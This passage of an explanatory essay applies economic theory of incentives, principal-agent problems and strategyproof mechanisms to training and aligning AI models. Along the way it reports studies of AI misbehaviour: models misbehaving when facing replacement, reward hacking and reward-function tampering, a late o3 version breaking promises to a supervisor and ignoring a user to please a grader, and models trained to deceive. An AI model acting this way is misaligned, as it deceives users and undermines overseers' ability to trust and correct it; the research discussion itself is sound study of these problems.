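None of this happens with ranked instructors. The shop's instruction prevails even if the customer has 1,000 at stake, because she has no way to outbid it, and the chatbot earns nothing from the disagreement. Other results in common agency also depend on payment. When effort is hidden and the principals want different things, each one's bonus partly cancels the others', so the agent ends up with weak incentives. The economist Avinash Dixit used this to explain why government agencies, which answer to many principals, rarely have strong incentives. Because his explanation depends on payment, it is not a reason to expect weak effort from a chatbot with three instructors.

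It is hard to say how much AI researchers have used this theory. Kolt approaches the problem through the law, where "coprincipals" appoint one agent for the same matter. That category doesn't fit the shop and its customer either, since they didn't appoint an agent together. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger et al., 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people with different interests, and draws on voting theory and mechanism design. Common agency looks more promising when the agent is the AI company, because a company would respond to money. If it took subscriptions from customers and also charged shops for favourable mentions, both groups would be paying the same agent.

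### The chatbot as principal

The shop's chatbot could delegate some of its work. It could have one AI system check the stock, a second summarise reviews and a third work out delivery times, and then combine their reports into one answer. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) calls the supervising system the principal and the others its agents. Under this usage, the chatbot, which until now only took instructions, is a principal.

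Part of the economics applies well here. The review system has read text that the supervisor hasn't, and the supervisor can't interpret the system's inner workings and may see little or none of its reasoning. Economists would call this hidden information and hidden action. Rauba and colleagues add that the system's interests may conflict with the supervisor's, and cite experiments in which models pursued their own covert goals.

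The difficulty is what the supervisor can do about it. Rauba and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a gold mine. The worker can work hard at a cost of 10 or shirk for nothing. The mine yields 2,000 with probability 2/3 if he works and 1/3 if he shirks, and otherwise 500. Without a bonus he shirks, and the employer makes 1,000 on average. By the same formula as for the weedy lake, he needs a bonus of 10 / (2/3 − 1/3) = 30 for the good result. The employer then makes 1,480. (Rauba and colleagues print a bonus of 100 and a profit of about 1,433, which would be right only if hard work cost him about 33.)

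Rauba and colleagues define the principal as the party that splits up the task, assigns the parts, sees the results and combines them. Their definition doesn't require the principal to pay anyone or keep any gain, so a supervising chatbot can qualify even though it pays no wages. They also note that the mechanism designer may be the human who built the system. In the shop's case, the programmers seem the better candidates for principal, because they can have one system check another's stock report or replace an unreliable system. Whether a bonus would influence the review system depends on how it was trained.

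### Who can turn the job down

The gold-mine worker also can't quit. Rauba and colleagues exclude unemployment to keep the example simple, so the example lacks what economists call a *participation condition*: the agent must expect at least as much from the job as from the best alternative. Suppose the worker could earn 40 elsewhere. A bonus of 30 leaves him 10 after the cost of his effort, so he would quit. To keep him, the employer would have to raise the bonus to 75, and would make 1,450 instead of 1,480.

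An AI system usually has no better offer to leave for. It can decline a harmful request, but it does so under rules the company trained into it. An agent's inability to leave affects more than the size of its wage. It also removes the usual argument against steep performance pay, which is that an agent who dislikes risk must be paid extra to accept it.

The people and businesses around the chatbot can all leave. The AI company can refuse to serve the shop, the shop can change supplier, and the customer can close the window. OpenAI relies on the customer's ability to leave when it gives developers wide latitude over their users, arguing that overly restrictive developers will be "less competitive in an open market". This is a participation condition for the customer, and it protects her only if she can tell that the advice was bad and can shop elsewhere.

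### An early experiment with a shopping assistant

Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson tested language models directly for conflicts with a principal in *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, a simple online shopping task, and found that both sometimes overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 responded more to changes in what that person could know, while GPT-4 held more rigidly to the dispositions from its training. Both models are long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

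Whether a model's behaviour counts as a conflict between principal and agent depends on who the principal is. Phelps and Ranson treated the shopper as the principal, so a model that put its trained dispositions ahead of the shopper's wishes was in conflict with its principal. Under a ranking like OpenAI's, the model's developer outranks the user, so the same behaviour could be correct if the dispositions reflect a rule the developer intended.

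Newer tests measure other things. In a 2025 study cited by Rauba and colleagues, Lynch and colleagues put models from several companies in simulated settings where their goals conflicted with their employer's or they faced replacement. Misbehaviour was common across the models, and reliably absent only when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios to check how well its models follow the Model Spec, and it reports broad improvement over successive models. A good score means the model followed the right instruction, so a chatbot that sold the customer the premium grinder on the shop's orders could pass.

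## What an incentive is when the agent is trained

A kitchen shop that wants to sell more premium grinders can offer its human sales assistant a commission of 5 on each one. The assistant likes money and starts recommending the premium grinder after hearing about the offer. An AI company can do something that sounds similar by adding 5 to the training reward whenever its chatbot recommends the premium grinder. But telling the chatbot about the reward would achieve nothing. The reward has an effect only if the chatbot recommends the premium grinder during training, because the training algorithm then makes that recommendation more likely.

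People call both of these incentives, and researchers use the word in at least three exact senses:

- In economics, an agent has an incentive to do X if X gives it a higher payoff than the alternatives, judged by preferences it already has.
- In work on training, a model has an incentive to do X if the update rule strengthens X when X occurs. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal "locally increases the probability of that behavior". They don't assume that the model thinks about rewards.
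- In causal influence diagrams, which map how a decision affects a goal, an agent has an incentive to control or respond to something if every optimal policy would do so.

Researchers often describe training in terms of payment. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model answering factual questions gets a reward of 1 if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore "pays" only where the model is right more than half the time. A quiz contestant who read these rules could follow them from the first question. For the model, the rules show which habit training will strengthen, provided that the model sometimes tries both options and the grader judges correctly.

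### Two actions that pay 1 and 10

Suppose an agent can choose between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action B, which gives a reward of 10. An economic agent who knows this picks B immediately, and would still pick B if its reward were 1.01.

Now take a policy that has to learn from trying. It gives each action a score and chooses B with probability p = e^b / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two scores. (This is called a softmax, and has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.) After each try, the simplest training method changes the gap between the scores, b − a, in proportion to the reward. If the policy chose B, the gap grows by 10(1 − p). If it chose A, the gap shrinks by 1 × p. The policy chooses B with probability p, so the average change is

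p × 10(1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 9p(1 − p)

multiplied by whatever step size the developer has set. At p = 0.5 this comes to 2.25. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.009, which is 250 times smaller, although B is still better than A by exactly 9.

Even that average depends on rare events. A policy that chooses B once in a thousand tries has about a 90% chance of never choosing it in its first hundred. When that happens, each of those hundred updates makes B slightly less likely, because A also earns some reward. If training follows the average in small steps, going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 takes about 76 times as long as going from 0.5 to 0.9.

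The size of the reward also has a different effect. Raising B's payoff from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change the economic agent's choice, since it had already chosen B. With the simple training method, the same increase makes the average update 111 times larger. Agarwal and colleagues use a popular method called GRPO, which compares a small group of attempts at the same task and rescales the rewards within the group. If one attempt out of eight is B, the update is the same whether B pays 10 or 1,000. If all eight are A, the rewards are equal, so they don't change the policy.

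The effect of a reward given in training also outlasts the reward. The chatbot goes on recommending the premium grinder after training ends and the AI company stops giving rewards, whereas the shop's assistant no longer has a reason to push it once the shop withdraws the commission.

### What an optimal policy would control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives by what an optimal policy would do, so its definitions don't depend on how the agent learns. It represents a decision problem as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its utility. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

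One of their examples is a website that picks posts to get clicks:

- user's original opinions → website's model of the user → post shown → click
- post shown → user's later opinions → click

(The original opinions also affect the later ones.)

There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X alone took the value that some other decision would have given it. This condition is written E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U], where d is the other decision and both expectations are conditional on what the agent has observed. Suppose a website's users click on a political post 50% of the time, partly because it stirs them up, and on an apolitical post 35% of the time. The optimal policy for getting clicks is to show the political post. If users had the calmer opinions that the apolitical post leaves behind, they would click on the political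 post only 30% of the time. Because 30% differs from 50%, the website has an incentive to control its users' opinions. In this example the incentive determines which post users see, because without the effect on opinions the apolitical post would get more clicks (35% compared with 30%).

An agent has a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy would make a different decision after some change to X. The website may have one on the user's original opinions, since it can often get more clicks by fitting the post to them.

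These definitions let a designer check for possible incentives by looking at the arrows. A control incentive on X is possible exactly when arrows lead from the decision through X to the utility. A response incentive is possible exactly when arrows lead from X to the decision after the designer removes any arrows into the decision from information that is no use to it. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. A program that uses the school as an input then has a response incentive on race, even if race is not an input. It has none on gender, which in this example doesn't affect grades.

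The designer can also remove an incentive by changing the objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the website for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The user's later opinions then have no effect on the reward, so the website chooses the apolitical post. The website might still change people's opinions as a side effect. This doesn't count as a control incentive, because the change doesn't affect the reward. The arrows don't show how strong an incentive is.

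This sense of "incentive" is closer to the economist's than to the one used in training. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that it lets us imperfectly predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how the agent works, as long as the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A trained policy may not meet that condition. Action B is optimal whether the policy tries it half the time or once in a thousand, but a policy that rarely tries it may not learn to choose it. Similarly, a website that never showed political posts in training wouldn't have learned how they affect clicks. The diagram shows a designer what to expect if training fully succeeds.

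Everitt and colleagues also distinguish their work from mechanism design. Private information matters little to them because they take the position of someone building the agent, who needs to know what its objective will lead it to do.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

If a trained agent wanted reward as a worker wants money, the economic and training senses of "incentive" would largely match. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that trained agents usually won't want reward in this way. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

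In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at that moment are probably about trash, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button is the source of its reward. But training has never strengthened any tendency to go after the button, so the robot has no particular reason to start. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the new term doesn't sound like something anyone would want.

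One objection is that theorems show reinforcement learning ends in the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as thorough exploration, and that a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but says that training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

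Several researchers disagreed with *Reward is not the optimization target* in its comments. Paul Christiano expected that training would, over time, favour choosing the actions most likely to bring reward, because in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world this would tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Jacob Cannell argued that an agent able to foresee how rewards will change it must already be planning with a model of the world, and that such an agent would choose the higher reward. Turner later limited the essay's scope to methods that adjust a policy directly, without such a model. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that an AI system trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highest.

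The two sides of the disagreement focus on different parts of the formula from the two-action example, where the average update is p(1 − p) times the gap in reward. Turner's argument is mostly about p, because training can't strengthen a habit of acting for the sake of reward if the policy never does so. Christiano and Finnveden focus on the gap, which favours pursuing reward wherever that leads to different actions from doing the task. Suppose a model thinks about its grader 10% of the time and earns 0.02 more when it does. The average update is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0018, which is tiny but keeps pushing in the same direction. So a lot depends on whether models think about their graders at all when this kind of training begins.

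Turner has since changed his mind on that point. Many readers asked him whether "reward hacking" by language models proved him wrong. He answers in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the term covers two behaviours. A model can pursue the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it. It can also find an unintended solution that scores well, such as copying the expected answers into its code. Turner says that nearly all observed cases are unintended solutions. Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged it towards doing so.

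Turner concedes, though, that he had overlooked that language models read about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. In the formula, p may no longer be close to zero. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. One commenter thought that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", but that their idea of the task is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with the code that tests them.

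### Changing what a model believes about its reward

An economist could test whether a worker cares about a bonus by changing it and watching what the worker does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on early and late versions of o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

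| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend in coding style, where the documents described each party's preferences, such as for one way of writing a loop over another. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. When the conflict was between other parties, its choices changed much less.

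The model learns the beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect a test. GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's newer models, suspected a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

The late version seems to respond to an incentive in the economist's sense, because its behaviour depended on what it believed would be rewarded. It still isn't Turner's reward optimizer, because it broke a promise in order to finish the task, whereas Turner's agent would give up the task to get the reward. One transcript comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, and the model ignored the request because it could see that a grader rewarded even ones. But Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript by hand. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants approval for some other purpose, and it's a separate question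 whether either has preferences in the economist's sense.

### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply the economics of crime to training. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of getting caught. Their offender is a *solver*, a model that answers questions and may give a confident wrong answer. A second model, the *auditor*, decides whether to have the answer checked.

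Here is an example of the game with invented payoffs. The solver gets 1, or −1 if an audit shows that it bluffed. It also gets an extra 0.5 for bluffing, which represents how ordinary training favours plausible answers. The auditor gets 1 for catching a bluff, and loses 0.5 for a false alarm and 0.1 for every audit.

If the auditor checks a fraction q of answers, bluffing adds 0.5 to the solver's payoff and subtracts 2q on average, so honesty is better for the solver when q is above 25%. If the solver is honest a fraction h of the time, an audit changes the auditor's payoff by an average of (1 − h) − 0.5h − 0.1, which is positive when h is below 60%. In the only equilibrium, the auditor therefore checks 25% of answers and the solver is honest 60% of the time.

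Suppose the designer lowers the solver's payoff for a caught bluff from −1 to −3. An audit rate of 12.5% is now enough to deter bluffing, so the auditor checks half as often and the solver is still honest 60% of the time. Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". To get more honesty, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. If the auditor loses only 0.125 for a false alarm, for example, the solver is honest 80% of the time.

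Agarwal and colleagues don't expect two models in training to settle at this equilibrium. If the solver becomes honest, the auditor gains nothing by checking and checks less, so bluffing raises the solver's reward again. They therefore adjust the rewards during training. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models with it for a while, and scores the results with a separate table of what people want. In that table, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer that the auditor catches 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, and an uncaught wrong answer −1. The controller then tends to choose sets that have recently scored well.

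The experiments used programming problems and two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined. The other, the auditor, wrote a one-line test meant to expose a bug, or declined. With changing rewards, wrong solutions ended at 28.6% of all attempts on held-out problems, which is 52% lower than the 59.8% for the best of the other methods. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of contest problems, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for a pair of models trained on fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

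A large part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver that trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems than the one with fixed rewards, and did worse by the designers' own table. It mostly declined problems it couldn't solve. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, it failed 99% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 85% of all problems. But a solver can easily get a low rate of wrong answers without being useful. One that trained alone and received 0.1 for declining gave wrong answers only 1% of the time, because it declined 97.5% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so the exact percentages could change if the experiment were repeated.

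### When an equilibrium predicts what training produces

One of the comparison runs shows both the use and the limits of equilibrium reasoning. With fixed rewards that looked reasonable, the auditor nearly stopped inspecting, and just past the middle of training it was declining 99.7% of the time. The game predicts this kind of drop, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the auditor having too little incentive to keep inspecting once correct solutions became common.

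But the game also predicts that an auditor will start checking again when there are enough errors to catch. At the end of this run, about 60% of the solver's held-out attempts were wrong, so someone who knew only the payoffs would probably have expected the auditor to resume, yet it still wrote almost no tests. The two-action example suggests one reason. GRPO compared eight of the auditor's attempts at a time, and if each attempt has a 0.3% chance of containing a test, only about 2.4% of groups contain any test at all. The auditor could learn almost nothing about the value of auditing from the other groups. It may also have been bad at writing tests, and an invalid test reduced its reward by 2.

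Equilibrium reasoning works best when models often try the relevant actions during training, and training runs long enough and reaches a stable outcome. The easiest case is an action that is better whatever the others do, like an honest bid in a second-price auction, because the average update then always favors that action. A balance like the one between solver and auditor is harder to predict because each model's best action depends on what the other is currently doing, and learning can cycle without settling.

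The reward may also be only part of what training maximises. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* gives the usual penalty for straying from the original model a weight of 0.2. Suppose a model would get a question right 60% of the time if it answered, but at first it answers only half the time and otherwise says "I don't know". An economic agent would always answer, because answering earns 0.6 on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0.5. With the textbook version of the penalty at that weight, the best policy multiplies the odds of answering by e^(0.1/0.2), or about 1.65, so the model would answer only 62% of the time even after perfect training.

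People don't always play the equilibrium either. In the laboratory inspection games that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment does reduce inspection, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts.

A model that reasons about its grader, like the late version of o3, can respond to a reward it has only read about. This makes a low p less of an obstacle and makes results about agents who compare payoffs more relevant, including results on peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. But such a model would respond to what it believes the grader rewards, and the designer may not know what the model believes.

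## Incentive compatibility: whose honesty is guaranteed

Incentive compatibility is the condition that participants do best by being honest. Before relying on a theorem about it, a reader needs to know who sends the reports and what they could lie about. In alignment research, those who might lie include people who compare answers for RLHF, models that answer questions, and AI agents whose abilities are unknown. Some writers also apply the term to society as a whole, where it can be unclear who, if anyone, sends reports.

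### Two versions of the condition

Let θᵢ be participant i's true type, θᵢ′ another type that i could report, and θ₋ᵢ the reports of everyone else. The mechanism f turns reports into an outcome, and uᵢ gives the value of that outcome to i. The mechanism is *strategyproof*, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if for every participant and all values of θᵢ, θᵢ′ and θ₋ᵢ,

uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

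The others' reports may be true or false. A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if honesty is best on average, given what i believes about the others' types and provided that the others are honest:

E[uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ]

The second-price auction is strategyproof. The auction in which the winner pays half of her report is only Bayesian incentive compatible. Suppose Anna values the item at 10 and thinks Ben's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. If she reports r, she wins with probability r/20, and winning gains her 10 − r/2. Her average gain is greatest when she reports her true value, r = 10. But if she finds out that Ben will report 7, she should report slightly more than 7 and pay about 3.50 instead of 5.

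The revelation principle doesn't turn Bayesian incentive compatibility into strategyproofness. The new mechanism is strategyproof if the strategies that honesty replaces were best whatever the other participants did, but only Bayesian incentive compatible if they were best only against the others' equilibrium strategies.

You can also think of a strategyproof mechanism as a set of menus. The other participants' reports determine your menu, and the mechanism gives you the item on it that you say you like best. Ben's bid of 7 gives Anna the menu "the painting for 7, or nothing", and she has no reason to misstate which she prefers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea from the economists Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg.

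### Evaluators who exaggerate

Suppose three evaluators want a chatbot's answers to be 2, 4 and 9 paragraphs long, respectively. Each reports a length, and the developer uses the mean. If everyone is honest, the mean is 5. But the third evaluator can get exactly 9 by reporting 21. Even if the other two exaggerate in the other direction and report 0, the lowest length allowed, the third can still get 9 by reporting 27.

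If the developer uses the median, honest reports give 4, and the third evaluator can't raise it. With the others at 2 and 4, the third evaluator's menu contains the lengths from 2 to 4, and an honest report of 9 already gets them 4, the closest available. The evaluator who wants 2 can only push the median up, and the one who wants 4 already has it. No one gains by lying because each person has one favourite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it.

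The median can also produce a larger total loss than the mean does when everyone reports honestly. If each person's loss is the square of the distance from their favourite length, the total loss is 26 at the mean and 29 at the median. Once the third evaluator lies, the mean produces a length of 9, and the total loss is 74.

Evaluators in RLHF choose between answers instead of reporting a number, but they can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks the longer answer 73% of the time seems to prefer it by about one point, while someone who picks it 99% of the time seems to prefer it by about 4.6. An evaluator with a mild preference for long answers can therefore appear to have a very strong one by choosing the longer answer every time.

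*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies evaluators who lie in this way. In its model, each of k evaluators scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights. An honest evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while a strategic evaluator can choose as if they had any weights.

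"Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" finds that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof. One such method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, aims for the highest average reward. In the paper's example, answers have two features, which we can call clarity and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on warmth. One evaluator cares only about clarity and the other only about warmth. If both report honestly, the method picks A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. But if the first evaluator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes clarity, A appears to be worth 0 to her and the method picks B. She gains 0.25 and the other evaluator loses 0.5. In a worse example, a single evaluator reduces the average reward to almost zero by faking a strong opinion about a feature that nobody cares about.

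Economists would often use payments to stop this. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, charges each person for the loss their report causes the others. The first evaluator's lie would then cost her 0.5 and gain her only 0.25. Rawat describes work that applies such payments to training language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and ask what a developer can do without them.

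Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of evaluators, however much data it has. They treat the answers as candidates in an election and use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose each of ten evaluators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to all of them. Following one evaluator gives an average value of 0.1, even if that evaluator is picked at random. Choosing between two fixed answers can be even worse, because both may be worth 0 to everyone.

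### How the pessimistic median works

This limit is a worst case over all possible sets of answers, so a method can avoid it by assuming more about the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the *pessimistic median*, which first fits separate weights to each evaluator's choices, with a margin of error around them. It then takes each combination of weights within those margins and finds the median weight on every feature. Finally, it picks the policy whose worst score across these medians is highest.

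The method assumes that the model can vary each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then includes as much as possible of any feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of any with a negative one. As with the lengths, a lie can only move a median away from what the liar wants. But the clarity and warmth example doesn't meet the assumption that features vary independently, because no answer in it scores 0.75 on clarity and 0.5 on warmth. A chatbot's answers couldn't meet it either if the features included both detail and brevity.

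Even under this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the fitted weights may let an evaluator gain a little by lying. The upper bound on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover every policy that a lie could bring about, whereas guarantees for RLHF with honest evaluators usually require them to cover only the best policy.

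The policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, but the number of comparisons per person has to grow much faster than the number of people. One part of the error is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of people and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. If a developer doubles the number of people, each person has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this part of the error constant. The median also has to approach the mean as the group grows, which doesn't happen in every population. If six people in ten mildly dislike jokes and the other four love them, the median weight on jokes stays negative however many people the developer asks, although the mean is positive.

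### When evaluators can only lie about which answer they prefer

Ordinary RLHF is open to manipulation mostly because evaluators can misstate how strongly they prefer an answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it approaches a strategyproof rule if evaluators can misstate which answer they prefer but not how strongly. In this case, each evaluator always picks the same side of a given comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, and that the model faces the same mix of comparisons in training and in use.

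The trained model then behaves, on average, as if it drew an evaluator at random for each choice and chose the answer that person preferred. If it had only one pair of answers to learn from, and 73 out of 100 evaluators preferred a, it would choose a 73% of the time. An evaluator who prefers a but votes for b only makes b more likely.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because evaluators in Kleine Buening and colleagues' setup can also fake the strength of their preferences. This result covers a model that chooses answers at random, in proportion to the fitted probabilities. If developers then train the model towards the highest-scoring answers, they remove the random draw the proof relies on.

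The random draw can also lead to bad outcomes. If 99 people mildly prefer an answer that would do serious harm to the hundredth, the model would give that answer 99% of the time. In theory, there is no limit to how far such a rule can fall short of the best policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because people in these datasets didn't disagree in such a lopsided way.

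### Whether evaluators would bother

Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" in RLHF than in elections. They give two reasons, that the number of alternatives is very large and that the result is a score for each alternative instead of a single winner. The size of the set probably does help, because evaluators can't easily foresee how a lie about one pair of answers will affect the scores of others. (They don't need to foresee it if they want something simple, such as longer answers.)

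Whether a rule produces a winner, a ranking or scores seems less important. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that a rule for producing a complete ranking of four or more alternatives can't be strategyproof if it treats all voters alike and adopts any ranking they all agree on. Scores also imply a ranking, so having a rule produce scores instead of a winner doesn't obviously remove the problem.

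*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes the opposite view to Dai and Fleisig, and describes annotators as "strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". How much annotators gain from being strategic depends on who they are. Someone who compares answers for an hourly wage has little to gain from changing a chatbot's politics, but a campaign group that asks its members to rate a public chatbot has more to gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what such people could achieve, but we can't learn from a proof how many of them try.

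Dai and Fleisig expect more trouble from poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases. An evaluator with poor incentives may click on an answer without reading either one. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, therefore model effort together with truthfulness. They define three properties that a mechanism for collecting comparisons should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. Only the second is a version of the honesty condition. The others, as their names suggest, are about evaluators who don't inform themselves and about how hard evaluators work. Manyika and colleagues propose a mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three.

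### Scoring answers that nobody can check

*Peer prediction* is a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. It scores each person's report by comparing it with other people's reports.

In the simplest version, two people look at the same thing and each gets 1 if their reports agree. In an example from *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a person who sees x believes that her peer also saw x with probability 0.7, and y with probability 0.3. If her peer is honest, she earns 0.7 on average by reporting x and 0.3 by reporting y, so honesty is an equilibrium. But both could also report x every time without looking, and always earn 1.

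*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) finds the same weakness in more elaborate schemes. Everyone can report something easy to see, such as an essay's length instead of its quality, and earn more than they would by reporting their real judgment. Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, therefore want a scheme in which honesty is an equilibrium, no other equilibrium pays more, and honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that skips the work.

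Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one of these answers (the target) is, then reads a second model's answer (the source) and estimates again. The source's score is

log P(target | source) − log P(target)

If the source raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, it scores log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it misleads the expert into lowering the estimate to 10%, it scores about −0.69. An answer that is always the same scores 0, because it doesn't change the estimate. So the models can't gain anything by all repeating one phrase, as the two people in the simplest version could. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up the scores.

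Qiu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that participants and experts share beliefs about how answers are correlated. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for each participant to give its own answer and each expert its real estimates, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. But other equilibria may give the same reward. For example, if every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts expected it, the answers would predict one another equally well.

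Another theorem allows beliefs to differ, and honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. Suppose one answer never changes the probability of another by more than a factor of about 2.7, and people's probabilities never differ by more than this factor. For a question with four options, the formula guarantees that nobody gains more than 0.1 by lying, with 95% confidence, once there are about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Fewer may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

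### What happens to the guarantee in training

A model in training doesn't compare payoffs as the theorem's participants do. Qiu and colleagues write that using the scores for training turns incentive compatibility into the "local optimality of honest policies". This means that once all the models are honest, none can score higher on average by changing alone. It doesn't show that training will make dishonest models honest, or that several models won't change together.

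In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pairing an answer that had a high peer prediction score with one that had a low score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct judgments of the answers worked less well, whether the judgments came from SmolLM or from a model with 7 billion parameters.

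The answers for this training came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so the scores came from a group already close to the honest equilibrium. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four participants were deceptive. The theorem allows this because it only rules out gains for a participant that lies while the others are honest. With a much smaller expert, a participant that switched to honesty by itself usually still raised its score.

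Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to detect deception, and found that they often worked better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and so depends more on what the source tells it. Results varied between pairs of models. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80% of questions, but an expert with 3 billion parameters did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44%. The experiments covered models of up to 405 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier.

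### Honest reports and true statements

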